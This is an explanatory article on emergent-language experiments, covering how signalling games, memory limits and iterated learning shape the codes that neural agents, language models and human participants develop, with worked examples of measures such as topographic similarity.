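# Cognitive constraints and the languages that artificial agents invent

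## What is an emergent language experiment?

An emergent language is a code that artificial agents develop among themselves because a task rewards being understood, with no language given in advance. The agents are computer programs, today mostly neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable weights. In a typical experiment, researchers give one agent information that another agent needs, let the agents pass symbols to each other, and train them according to whether they succeed at the task. The symbols start out meaningless and usually acquire meanings over many thousands of rounds. The researchers then examine how many things the code can tell apart, how long its messages are, and whether the parts of a message have meanings of their own.

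The research began as a way to study how human language began, a process that left no records. It has since taken ideas from linguistics, cognitive science and developmental psychology about why human languages are the way they are. People forget, avoid effort, see some differences better than others, and learn a whole language from a small sample of it. Neural networks have different limits. Much of the field's work involves giving agents a limit that people have and checking how it affects the code they invent.

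### One round of the game

By far the most common task, according to the survey by Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026), *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, is the signalling game. A sender sees something and sends a message, and a receiver must identify the thing from the message. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, built a version that shows all the working parts. They took 463 everyday concepts such as cat, sofa and car, and described each by a list of 573 yes-or-no attributes (has a tail, is black, has wheels). A round then goes like this:

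1. The program picks one concept at random as the target and four others as distractors.
2. The sender gets the target's attribute list and nothing else. It does not know what the distractors are. Its first layer turns the list into a row of numbers, which a recurrent network (one that produces a sequence item by item and keeps a running memory of it) turns into a message.
3. To build the message, the network assigns a probability to each of 100 available symbols, and the program draws one symbol according to those probabilities. That symbol affects the probabilities for the next one. The message ends when the draw lands on a special stop symbol or when it reaches a length limit. The result is a string of arbitrary numbers, such as 22 2 0.
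4. The receiver gets the message and all five candidates, with no mark on the target. It turns the message into a row of numbers and does the same for each candidate, then scores each candidate by how well its row matches the message's row. A better match means a higher probability, and the program draws the receiver's choice from those probabilities.
5. If the choice is the target, both agents get a reward of 1. Otherwise both get 0.

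The two networks share no weights, and nobody tells either of them what a good message would look like.

### How reward changes the two networks

Reinforcement learning trains a system on the outcomes of its actions, without showing it the right ones. The system acts partly at random, and the training procedure makes whatever it did before a reward more probable next time. In the 2018 game both agents adjust their weights to increase this quantity:

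$$R \left( \sum_{l} \log p_{\text{sender}}(\text{symbol}_l) + \log p_{\text{receiver}}(\text{choice}) \right)$$

Here $R$ is the reward, the sum covers the symbols in the message, and each $p$ is the probability the network gave to the action it took. If the round succeeds, $R$ is 1, so training raises the probability of sending that message for that target and of making that choice given that message. If it fails, $R$ is 0 and the round has no effect on training.

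In most implementations, agents also learn from failed rounds. *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (Rita, Michel and colleagues, 2024), a handbook chapter for linguists, recommends subtracting the average reward from $R$. With five candidates, untrained agents succeed about one time in five, so the average starts near 0.2. A success then counts as +0.8 and a failure as −0.2, so a message that led to a wrong choice becomes slightly less likely. The subtraction also makes learning steadier, which matters because the sender finds out only whether a round went well, not which symbol helped.

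A first word arises by luck. Suppose the sender happens to emit symbol 22 for a car and the receiver happens to pick the car. Both agents become slightly more likely to do the same the next time a car comes up, and each success strengthens the pairing further. Any other symbol would have worked as well.

The random draw in step 3 is also why researchers use reinforcement learning. Ordinary neural network training passes a detailed error signal backwards through every calculation, but the signal can't pass through a random draw from a list of symbols. Some researchers replace the draw with a smooth approximation during training, which lets the receiver's error flow back into the sender. Rita and colleagues consider this less realistic because it treats the two agents as if their minds were connected. The receiver is easier to train because the experimenter can reveal the right answer. After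 each failed round in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026), the listener learns which object the speaker meant, while the speaker's weights stay the same.

Rewarding success does not by itself produce a precise language. The number of possible messages, called the channel capacity, is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the message length. With 100 symbols and a limit of two per message, the agents of Lazaridou and colleagues had 10,000 possible messages. On average they used 31, for 363 training concepts, and still won 92% of rounds. If about twelve concepts share each message, the chance that any of four random distractors shares the target's message is roughly one in nine. When one does, the receiver still has a 50% chance of guessing right. Agents using such a code can win around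 94% of rounds, so they gain little reward by improving it. When the limit rose to ten symbols, the agents used 355 messages and won 98.5% of rounds. The longer code had greater expressivity, the ability to tell meanings apart.

Other games change the receiver's task or the players. In a reconstruction game, the receiver has no candidates to choose from and must rebuild a description of the object from the message alone, so a vague code hurts performance more. Toquebiau and colleagues draw each pair of players from a larger population, and every agent both speaks and listens. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), the players are large language models, which start with human meanings and have to attach new signals to them.

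### Compositional and holistic codes

A language is compositional when the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. For example, anyone who knows *small*, *cat* and the plural *-s* can work out what *small cats* means. A holistic language gives each whole meaning its own message, whose parts mean nothing by themselves. Both kinds can be perfectly precise, but a holistic language usually gives a learner more to store. To name every combination of ten colours and ten shapes, a holistic language needs 100 unrelated words and a compositional one needs 20. With three more features of ten values each, the holistic language needs 100,000 words and the compositional one needs 50.

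Most researchers in the field measure where a code lies between these poles by its topographic similarity, the correlation between distances among meanings and distances among their messages. Simon Kirby and Henry Brighton, who study the evolution of language, proposed the measure in 2006, and Lazaridou and colleagues brought it into deep learning. The measure assumes that similar meanings get similar messages in a compositional language.

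A simple example has four meanings: red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square. In an orderly code, their messages are *ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd*, so the first letter gives the colour and the second the shape. A scrambled code assigns the same messages in a different order: *ac*, *bd*, *ad*, *bc*. The four meanings form six pairs. For each pair, the distance between the meanings is the number of features in which they differ, and the distance between their messages is the smallest number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.

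| Pair of meanings | Features that differ | Orderly code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | 1 | ac, ad: 1 | ac, bd: 2 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | ac, bc: 1 | ac, ad: 1 |
| red circle, blue square | 2 | ac, bd: 2 | ac, bc: 1 |
| red square, blue circle | 2 | ad, bc: 2 | bd, ad: 1 |
| red square, blue square | 1 | ad, bd: 1 | bd, bc: 1 |
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | bc, bd: 1 | ad, bc: 2 |

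The usual correlation is Spearman's, which works on ranks. Every column has four 1s and two 2s. The 1s tie for the four lowest ranks and get 2.5 each, the 2s get 5.5 each, and the mean rank is 3.5. So every 1 is one rank below the mean, and every 2 is two ranks above it. For each row, we multiply the deviation in the meaning column by the deviation in the message column, and then we add up the products. The total is 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 12 for the orderly code and −2 + 1 − 2 − 2 + 1 − 2 = −6 for the scrambled code. Dividing by the largest possible total, which is 12, gives the orderly code a score of 1 and the scrambled code a score of −0.5.

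There are 24 ways to assign the four messages to the four meanings. Eight of them score 1 and the other sixteen, including the scrambled code, score −0.5, so the average is exactly 0. This fits the rule of thumb in *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019) that holistic languages score around 0 and perfectly compositional ones close to 1, but with only four meanings a single arbitrary code can score far from the average. The scrambled code still has some structure. Its first letter reliably gives the shape, *a* for circles and *b* for squares, but its second letter has no meaning of its own, since *c* goes with red for a circle and with blue for a square.

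Scores from real experiments tend to fall in between. The codes in the 2018 game scored 0.13 with two-symbol messages and 0.26 with ten-symbol messages. A regular code can also score below 1 if its units differ in length, because changing one feature may then take one edit in some messages and three in others. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) handles this by reporting each score as a fraction of what a perfect code would get on the same objects. The calculation also requires a list of features for every meaning, which is easy to write for coloured shapes but hard for photographs. Researchers dispute whether the measure misleads in more serious ways, but it remains standard in the field, along with tests on new combinations of familiar features.

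### Where the experiments came from

The signalling game comes from philosophy. Many philosophers had held that words get their meaning by convention, but others, including Bertrand Russell, objected that people could hardly have agreed on the first words without already having a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts that David Lewis took this objection as a reason to look for a theory of convention that needs no agreement, explicit or tacit. Lewis's *Convention* (1969) defines a convention as a regularity that people keep to because they expect others to, where a different regularity would have worked as well.

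The signalling game applies this to meaning. With two situations and two signals, there are two equally good perfect codes, and once both players use one of them, neither gains by switching alone. The game also has worse stable outcomes. If the sender always sends the same signal, the receiver may as well ignore it, and then the sender has no reason to change. Game theorists call it partial pooling when several situations share a signal, and Lazaridou and colleagues recognised their 31-message code as a case of it. Lewis's analysis shows which codes are stable, but not how players who start without a code would reach one.

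Researchers took up that question with computer simulations in the 1990s. In *A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary* (1995), Luc Steels already tied language to cognitive constraints, arguing that languages grow more complex mainly because speakers need to communicate successfully with limited time to speak and to process what they hear. In his later Talking Heads experiment, robots invented words for what they saw through their cameras, and the resulting language bore little resemblance to natural language, as *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016) notes. Kirby modelled populations in which new members learn from older ones, who eventually die, and found that compositional language could arise without biological evolution. This was an early form of iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the output of an earlier learner. Researchers mostly hand-built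 the agents in these simulations to study one question, and Boldt and Mortensen point out in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) that such designs tightly restrict which languages can appear.

Other researchers have run similar experiments with people instead of artificial agents. In 2008, Kirby and colleagues studied language transmission in the laboratory with human learners. Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2018), in *David Lewis in the lab*, had small groups play Lewis's signaling game and found that they quickly settled on meanings for the signals. Researchers can compare the neural experiments with studies like these, though human studies can't run for a thousand generations.

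The deep-learning wave dates from about 2017. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, showed two networks a pair of photographs, told the sender which one was the target, and let it send a single symbol to the other. The networks succeeded in 99 to 100% of test games. One type of sender used only two symbols, which seemed to separate living from non-living things. In 2018 Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni trained agents on the same game and then tested them on blobs of random noise. The agents did nearly as well as on photographs, so the symbols probably encoded comparisons of shallow visual properties, and high success no longer counted as evidence of word-like meaning. Later experiments made the game harder, with longer messages, up to about a thousand candidates, and populations of agents instead of pairs.

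### Two aims

Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, divide the field by purpose. Some researchers want to explain human language, so they ask under what conditions a code comes to resemble it and what is special about people. Others want to build agents that communicate well with each other and eventually with us.

For engineers, success at the task matters most. Robots can use an irregular code if it works, although people who need to read it will want something more regular. By 2024, Boldt and Mortensen had found many proofs of concept but no task that emergent communication had definitively helped with.

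The scientific aim is more demanding, because we can learn about people from a model only so far as it resembles them in the relevant respects. Lazaridou and Baroni write that agents develop a code good enough for the task, and that hoping for further virtues "is wishful thinking". Suppose someone claims that human languages have a certain feature because human memory is limited. If agents with ample memory fail to develop the feature, that doesn't count against the claim. If they develop it anyway, the limit isn't necessary, at least for learners of that kind. If the feature appears only once the experimenter restricts memory, that is evidence that the restriction can produce it. To draw any of these inferences, the experimenter must be able to add and remove the human constraint.

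Machine learning researchers call such an addition an inductive bias, meaning anything in a learner's design or training that makes it favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, review three features of human language that neural agents at first failed to reproduce. Each feature appeared once researchers added a bias modelled on people. Earlier, in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022) thought that most experiments lacked two constraints: limited memory and taking turns at speaking and listening.

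Rita and colleagues advise rewarding agents only for communicating successfully, so that any structure in their messages comes from the task and the agents' own limits. An experimenter who instead rewarded compositional messages directly would get them, but would learn nothing about why people use them.

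## How does limited memory shape a language?

Speech arrives at five or six syllables per second, according to *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* (Cornish, Dale and colleagues, 2017). The raw memory of a sound lasts less than a tenth of a second, and people can hold only about four to seven unrelated items in order. Christiansen and Chater (2015), in *The Now-or-Never bottleneck*, argue from facts like these that listeners must process each piece of speech immediately, because new input soon overwrites it.

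People cope by chunking, which means storing a familiar run of items as one item. Hardly anyone can repeat the letters *d w n a o g i r n e w d* after hearing them once. The same twelve letters in the order *g a r d e n w i n d o w* are easy, because the listener has only two words to remember. Christiansen and Chater argue that listeners chunk at every level, turning sounds into words, words into phrases and phrases into the gist of what someone meant. They argue that each level lasts longer in memory than the one below. They call this Chunk-and-Pass processing, and think it explains why languages have levels at all, with meaningless sounds making up words and words making up sentences.

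Endress and Katzir (2016), in *Linguistics, cognitive psychology, and the Now or Never bottleneck*, question both the premise of this argument, that people permanently lose whatever they don't process quickly, and whether so much would follow from it. Another commentary from the same set of replies proposes testing the idea on sign languages, because signers use different senses and muscles from speakers and so have different memory limits. If the bottleneck were responsible for levels, one might expect a new sign language to develop them quickly, but recent evidence suggests that this may not happen.

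The best-documented effect of limited memory on grammar concerns nested clauses, which Christiansen and Chater (2015) discuss in *The language faculty that wasn't*. "The manager hired the clerk that lost the letter that turned up" is easy to follow. "The letter that the clerk that the manager hired lost turned up" has the same content, but the listener has to keep the letter and the clerk in mind while waiting for their verbs. English speakers read such sentences aloud as if they were lists of random words, and they judge them ungrammatical. Studies of seven languages, including Finnish and Latin, found almost no such sentences in speech. A fixed memory limit can't be the whole explanation, though, because Spanish and English readers have different amounts of trouble with the same construction, and practice makes simpler nested clauses easier. Christiansen and Chater conclude that the limit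 works through experience, because people handle the sequences they know, which depend on their language.

### Fifteen strings of letters

If people remember familiar chunks best, a set of sequences passed from one person's memory to the next should come to reuse the same chunks. Cornish and colleagues tested this in an iterated learning experiment with eight chains of ten University of Edinburgh students. The sequences had no meaning and were not used to communicate.

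The first person in each chain received 15 strings of consonants, five each of three, four and five letters, such as *SLW* and *XWLKW*. The researchers built the strings to have as little pattern as possible. Each set used six consonants exactly ten times each, and no pair of adjacent letters occurred more than three times. In training, a string appeared on the screen for one second, and three seconds later the participant typed it from memory. Participants went through the set six times. In a surprise test afterwards, they had to type all 15 strings in any order. Their answers, including any mistakes, became the next person's training set.

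The researchers told participants that this was a memory experiment. They never called the strings a language or mentioned that anyone else would see the answers. After each session they swapped the letters for new ones so that accidental acronyms and easy typing patterns could not build up.

| Measure | First person in the chain | Tenth person |
|---|---|---|
| Recall error (0 is perfect) | 0.39 | 0.18 |
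| Strings recalled exactly, out of 15 | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| Reuse of chunks | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Average string length, in letters | 3.93 | 4.21 |

The recall error is the number of edits needed to turn a recalled string into the nearest string in the training set, adjusted for length. The researchers measured the reuse of chunks by averaging how often each pair and triple of adjacent letters in a string had occurred in the previous person's set. For *KXL*, this is the average of the frequencies of *KX*, *XL* and *KXL*.

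By the tenth person, recall was much better even though the strings were no shorter. In one chain, many of the final strings began with *KX* or *KS*. Error probably fell partly because the strings grew more alike, so even a guess was likely to be close to one of them. Guessing doesn't explain the number of exact matches as easily, though a participant who knows the common chunks will sometimes guess a whole string correctly.

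Cornish and colleagues also asked whether the reuse resembled that of real language. They linked any two strings that shared a pair of adjacent letters, then did the same after shuffling the letters within each string. At the start of the chains, the shuffled strings were better connected. In each of the last three generations, the real strings were better connected, by 7 to 11%. For comparison, they took adults' speech to children and replaced each word with its part of speech, so that an utterance became a sequence such as noun, verb, preposition, noun. These sequences shared pairs about 10% more than their shuffled versions did. In both cases, the advantage over the shuffled version grew with length. It did not grow with length for digits from people's passwords, word counts read as digit strings, or numbers that people had made up at random.

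The experiment required the 15 strings to differ. Without this rule, the easiest set to remember would be one string repeated 15 times. Cornish and colleagues acknowledge that they forced this variety, and suggest that the need to avoid ambiguity has the same effect in real languages. Their result therefore shows what limited memory does to sequences that must stay distinct. The strings also had no meanings, so the chains produced reusable parts but not a compositional language, whose parts must mean something.

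### Word-like statistics in sequences of colours

Real words have other statistical properties besides reuse. Within a word, each syllable is a good predictor of the next, but the last syllable is a worse one because many different words could follow. In most languages, word frequencies also roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one.

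Arnon and Kirby (2024), in *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language*, looked for both properties in data from older experiments based on the electronic game Simon. Participants watched a sequence of twelve flashes in four colours, well above the four to seven items that people can usually hold in memory, and immediately tried to copy it by pressing buttons. Six chains of ten people took part. Each person copied 60 sequences, which were random for the first person in a chain and were the previous person's copies for everyone else. The experimenters had designed the game to test whether sequences become easier to copy, so nobody could have tuned it to produce words.

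To find possible words, Arnon and Kirby computed how likely each colour was, given the two before it. For a sequence of red, yellow and green this is

$$P(\text{green} \mid \text{red, yellow}) = \frac{\text{frequency of red, yellow, green}}{\text{frequency of red, yellow}}$$

with frequencies taken from all 60 sequences in the set. They then moved along each sequence and cut it wherever this probability fell sharply. In one late sequence it fell from 0.35 to 0.13, a ratio of 0.37. The cutoff was a ratio of 0.425, because only 5% of the drops in the random starting sets were that steep.

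Copying errors fell over the generations. The units between cuts shortened by about 0.17 colours per generation on average, and the colours within a unit became increasingly predictable from one another. Unit frequencies also became uneven. Almost every unit occurred once in the random sets, but by the end the most common units occurred five to ten times as often as the rarest, and the distribution had moved closer to Zipf's law.

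Participants also made fewer errors with sets whose frequencies were more uneven (a correlation of 0.52 between error and evenness). Since errors and evenness both fell over the generations, the correlation can't show that one caused the other. A causal link is plausible, though, because other experiments have found that people are better at finding the words in an artificial language when some words are much more common than others. Arnon and Kirby suggest a feedback loop in which copying errors make some pairs of colours slightly more common, the next person finds those pairs easier to copy, and so they spread. They add that their data can't test this directly.

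Neither experiment varied memory itself, for example by including a chain of people with unusually good memories or a chain with material so easy that memory hardly mattered. The link from limited memory to reusable parts is therefore a reasonable inference from what psychologists know about recall. With artificial agents, a researcher can change the agents' memory and keep everything else the same.

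### Agents that forget the conversation

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt to do this in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. In their game, an answerer sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values, which makes 64 possible objects. A questioner, who can't see the object, has to find out two of its three attributes, for instance colour and shape. The questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one symbol. They do this twice, and then the questioner guesses both values.

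The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. The agents learned to play all three versions of the game perfectly on the training objects.

| Symbols for questioner / answerer | Answerer's memory | Both values right on new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 64 / 64 | kept | 25.6% |
| 3 / 12 | kept | 38.5% |
| 3 / 4 | wiped after each reply | 74.4% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies as a name for the whole object. Such a holistic code does not help the agents describe objects they have not yet named.

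In the version with 3 and 12 symbols, the questioner used its first symbol to say which pair of attributes it wanted, and the answerer used its two replies together as a label for one of the 16 possible pairs of values. The second reply had no meaning without the first, so the code was not compositional, even though having one question per attribute and one answer per value looks ideal for a compositional code.

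In the last version, the answerer starts each reply with no memory of earlier exchanges. It can't tell whether it is answering the first question or the second, so it can't spread a label over two replies. The code that emerged was compositional: the questioner used one symbol to ask for shape, another for colour and a third for style, and the symbol 1 always meant blue in reply to the colour question.

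Kottur and colleagues cut the vocabulary and removed the memory at the same time, so their results can't show what each change did. Two replies, each chosen from four symbols, allow 16 sequences, exactly as many as there are pairs of values. An answerer with a memory could still have used those sequences as arbitrary labels for the pairs, so the small vocabulary alone would not have ruled out a holistic code. Now suppose the answerer has no memory, and that questions X and Y together must reveal colour and shape, while X and Z together must reveal colour and style. With no sequences to spare, the reply to X can depend only on colour and shape, and also only on colour and style, so it can depend only on colour. With twelve symbols, the reply would have had room for other information. Both restrictions were therefore needed to force the agents into this code.

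The test was small, with about 13 objects and six possible requests for each. Most of the remaining mistakes came from the answerer, which gave the wrong value for the right attribute. Even a compositional code does not help if one of the agents fails to recognise a new combination.

### Room in the message and room in the agent

Kottur and colleagues had restricted both the number of messages available and what an agent could retain. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2020) separated these limits in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*. They measured channel capacity in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possible messages. They used the number of adjustable weights in a network as a stand-in for model capacity, which is how much the network can store and compute.

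Their example has five shapes and five colours, hence 25 objects. A holistic code must distinguish 25 messages, which takes 5 bits, since $\log_2 25 \approx 4.6$. A compositional code names the shape and the colour separately. Each needs $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, which rounds up to 3, so a message takes 6 bits in total. But the holistic code needs 25 memory slots, one per object, while the compositional code needs only 10, one per shape and one per colour.

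In Resnick and colleagues' main experiment, the sender had to convey six features with ten values each, or a million combinations. A holistic code would need 20 bits and a million slots, while a compositional code would need 24 bits and 60 slots.

This suggests that a network that is too small should learn nothing useful, while one that is too large should store the training examples one by one and fail on new combinations. A network of intermediate size can't store every example but can store their parts, so it should develop a compositional code. To test this, Resnick and colleagues varied the message length from 19 to 25 bits and the total size of the two networks from about 72,000 to 1.5 million weights, with ten training runs for each combination. The receiver had to rebuild all six values from the message, and the test used pairs of values that had never occurred together in training.

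No network succeeded with messages of 20 bits or fewer. Networks with more weights could succeed with fewer bits than a compositional code requires, so they must have used some other code. The smallest networks succeeded only when the messages were long enough for a compositional code. Networks with up to about 366,000 weights often failed to capture the language, but larger ones almost always captured it.

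Resnick and colleagues did not find the upper limit they had predicted, a network size above which networks would memorise the training examples instead of learning a compositional code. One network with 971,400 weights did get every training example right and every validation example wrong, with a code that was not compositional, but this was a rare exception, and other runs of the same size generalised well. The researchers suggest that either their largest networks were still too small to memorise a million combinations, or networks of this design tend towards compositional codes anyway. By their rough estimate, a complete lookup table needs at least as many weights as the number of combinations times the bits per message. For the main experiment that is around 24 million, far more than any network they tried had. But they also found no upper limit in a smaller version with four features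 and 10,000 combinations, where the estimate is about 160,000 weights and their networks had up to 1.7 million. This makes it less likely that the networks were too small to memorise the combinations.

Work outside emergent communication also casts doubt on the upper limit. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) reports that networks came to handle new combinations of familiar parts as researchers scaled up the networks and the data. Although a larger network can memorise more, it usually doesn't seem to have to rely on memorisation.

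Smaller networks do invent more regular codes, which matches theories about people. Psychologists have long thought that learners with less memory, including young children, make a language more regular because they can't retain its rarer forms. Researchers who study group size make a related argument about remembering many partners. Conklin and Smith (2023) found the effect in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks* when they reduced the size of the agents' hidden layers, the rows of numbers a network computes internally. Conklin's thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), gives the averages over 20 runs. Variation, on a scale where 0 is perfectly regular and 1 is random, was 0.69 for large networks, 0.56 for medium ones and 0.50 for small ones. Topographic similarity rose from 0.14 to 0.21.

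The more regular codes did not generalise better. Networks of all three sizes got about 97.5% of ordinary test items right. On a harder test, with items unlike those in training, the large networks scored 81%, the medium ones 82% and the small ones 73%, though the small networks' scores varied a lot from run to run. A smaller network may be worse at using its code even when that code is more regular.

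### Why a small network does not forget like a person

Removing weights from a network limits how much it can learn in the long run, whereas the Now-or-Never bottleneck limits how much a person can hold in memory for a few seconds while more input keeps arriving. Adults know tens of thousands of words, so they have plenty of long-term storage, but they struggle with a phone number because it is new and they hear it only once.

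Agents in a signalling game rarely face the memory pressure that human listeners do. In the game of Kottur and colleagues, each agent reads just two symbols from its partner, with a running memory of 50 numbers. The symbols don't arrive too fast, and the second doesn't overwrite the first. Halving the memory to 25 numbers would slow the agent's training but give it no reason to chunk. To recreate the pressure on human listeners, a researcher would need messages long enough to overload the receiver, or a memory that decays while the message is still arriving.

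Human forgetting is also selective. The students in the experiment of Cornish and colleagues forgot the odd strings and kept the ones that resembled others, which made the sets more orderly. A smaller network may instead fail at the whole task. Resnick and colleagues found that their small networks sometimes failed at every message length. They attributed this to difficulty in learning, because networks of the same size had succeeded in other runs. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), a study of networks in general, found that simple cuts in capacity and uniform removal of connections were not enough to produce compositional solutions, and that which connections remained mattered more than how many. In the game of Kottur and colleagues, the answerer forgets everything between two replies, whereas a person in a conversation forgets the exact words but remembers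 the gist.

If a smaller network fails to develop a more compositional language, that is weak evidence about whether human memory limits shaped human language. To test this, researchers would have to limit what the agent retains from moment to moment while leaving intact the information it has organised.

### Language models with notebooks

Researchers can also vary memory by using language models as the agents. A frozen model's weights don't change during a game, so its only record of earlier rounds is the text the researchers give it, which they can control exactly. *From Signals to Structure* compares five such memory arrangements, with OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini as both sender and receiver.

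There are eight objects, one for each combination of red or blue, circle or square, and small or large. In each of 200 rounds, both agents see the same four candidates, and the sender also knows which one is the target. The sender sends a short, fixed-length message of arbitrary letters, and the receiver picks a candidate. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Afterwards both agents learn the correct answer. In all five arrangements, each agent sees a record of the last 20 rounds, but what else it has varies. The table gives results for messages of three letters from an alphabet of three, which allows 27 possible messages, averaged over three runs.

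| What the agents have besides the last 20 rounds | Accuracy in the last 50 rounds | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A public table of successful messages, which the program keeps for them | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| A private notebook of up to 150 words, rewritten every round | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| A private list of ten slots, with one edit allowed per round | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| The same list plus a general note to self | 0.46 | 0.12 |

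The public table worked best because agents only had to look up the answer, but that meant they weren't really forming a convention of their own. The lists did badly because agents let old and contradictory entries pile up. The general note was supposed to hold insights about the code, such as which position stands for colour. By about round 30 it had turned into advice already in the instructions, such as reusing mappings that had worked, and it stayed that way.

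The notebook's advantage over having no notes appeared when the researchers changed the number of possible messages. They tested both conditions at three capacities, with eight runs at capacity 8 and three runs at each of the others. The table shows average accuracy in the last 50 rounds and the standard deviation between runs.

| Possible messages | Notebook | No notes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.54 ± 0.17 | 0.54 ± 0.15 |
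| 25 | 0.87 ± 0.02 | 0.75 ± 0.08 |
| 64 | 0.76 ± 0.09 | 0.58 ± 0.14 |

With eight messages for eight objects, a perfect code is possible but must use every message. Runs in this condition either went fairly well or got stuck, with few in between, although some theorists had expected it to be the best condition for a compositional code. If the sender happens to use one message for two objects early on, the agents can repair the mistake only if both find the one unused message, which they rarely did. With 25 messages, the sender can move one of the objects to any of several unused messages.

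The agents without notes did worse with 64 messages than with 25. Over three runs, the drop could be due to chance, but it fits the rest of the pattern. The low score does not seem to come from the 20-round record being too short for so many messages. With records of 5, 10, 20 and 40 rounds, the agents without notes scored 0.50, 0.34, 0.52 and 0.52, while agents with a notebook scored 0.94 with a record of only 10 rounds.

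Forty rounds contain about five examples of each object, so the agents had some evidence about all of them but no settled code. An agent without notes must work out the code again every round from examples that may contradict each other, and its conclusions are gone by the next round. With a notebook, it can write its conclusions down once and keep using them. The researchers call this consolidation. It resembles human chunking more than a longer record would, because the agent stores what it concluded from its experience instead of the experience itself. With 25 messages and no notes, lengthening the record to 20 rounds raised scores from 0.46 to 0.80, but scores dipped at 40 rounds.

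Some senders with a notebook kept revising their notes and reused an old message for a new object, which undid what the receiver had learned. This is probably why accuracy with the notebook fell from 0.77 to 0.65 over the last hundred rounds in the setting with 27 messages.

Better memory did not make the codes compositional. Most agents ended up with holistic lists, one message per object. The clearest exception was a sender with 25 messages available, which wrote in its notebook that one letter meant red, another small, another circle, and so on. Its receiver kept a holistic list anyway, but the pair still reached 0.88, because a partly understood message is often enough to choose among only four candidates. At 25 messages, the agents without notes had higher topographic similarity than those with notes, 0.38 against 0.10. However, many of their objects shared a message with another object,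 so the code had lost expressivity, and the gap disappears at 64 messages. This result is therefore not good evidence that limited memory produces structure.

All these numbers come from one model, and many settings had only one run, including every test of record length. Each run's final score is based on 50 rounds, so a difference of 0.1 between two single runs could easily be due to chance. The researchers call the results indicative.

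A more basic problem is that the notebook experiment used too few objects to test the effect of limited memory. With eight objects, a holistic code takes eight entries and a compositional one takes six, two for each feature. Both fit easily into a notebook of 150 words or a list of ten slots, so the agents had almost nothing to gain from structure. In the experiment of Resnick and colleagues, a holistic code took a million entries and a compositional one took 60. The notebook experiment was never run with enough objects to fill the notebook.

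## Does passing a language to new learners give it structure?

In the experiment by Cornish and colleagues, letter strings became easier to remember as students passed them on, but the strings had no meanings. Nine years earlier, in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) had passed a language with meanings along the same kind of chain of learners.

In such a chain, the first person learns a random name for each thing, and each person's answers become the next person's lessons, as with the letter strings. Nobody in the chain is trying to improve the language, so any pattern that builds up must come from what learners remember, what they guess when they don't remember, and the experimenter's rules for passing the answers on.

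Psychologists had long used chains like this, often to study behaviour much simpler than language. Horner and colleagues found that both chimpanzees and children could pass a way of opening a puzzle box along a chain of up to ten individuals. The box opened in only two ways, so the method could change in almost no way as it was passed on, whereas a language with many names can change in many more.

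### Twenty-seven moving shapes

Kirby and colleagues used a language that named 27 scenes. Each scene showed a square, circle or triangle in black, blue or red, and the shape moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. The starting names were random strings of two to four syllables, and participants believed they were learning an alien language. Each participant saw 14 of the scenes with their names six times, then typed names for all 27. A program randomly chose 14 of these answers to show the next person and held back the other 13. Showing each new learner only part of the language creates a transmission bottleneck. Many participants didn't notice that the test included scenes they had never seen.

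The researchers ran four chains of ten people. They scored each person's error by how much their names differed from the previous person's, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The average error fell by 0.75 from the start to the end of the chains. Some of the later participants reproduced all 27 names exactly, including the 13 they had never seen.

They could do this because few names were left. The languages began with 27 different names and ended with two, four, four and five. By the fourth person in one chain, *tuge* meant anything that moved horizontally. By the eighth, *poi* meant anything that spiralled, and bouncing things had one name for each shape. Colour no longer affected the name, and the same eventually happened in the other three chains. One participant concluded that "color is not important to these aliens".

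The random split explains much of this. A name that belongs to a single scene has a 48% chance (13 in 27) of being held back, in which case the next person can't learn it. A name that covers three scenes disappears from the training set about one time in ten, and a name that covers nine almost never does. To last, a name must also cover scenes that are similar. If one name covered the black spiralling triangle and the red bouncing square, a learner who saw it with only one of them would have no reason to apply it to the other.

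Kirby and colleagues then ran four more chains with one change. If several scenes in the next person's training set shared a name, the program kept one of those scenes at random and held back the rest. The participants could not have known about this filter. The four languages ended with 12, 12, 16 and 23 different names, and the average error still fell by 0.43.

In one of these chains, the names had developed parts. All but one of the ninth person's names consisted of a piece for colour, a piece for shape and a piece for motion. Names for blue things began with *l*, and names for spiralling things ended in *pilu*. The exception was *renana*, for the bouncing red circle. A learner of this language has to memorise nine pieces and one irregular name instead of 27 names, and can name scenes that nobody has shown them.

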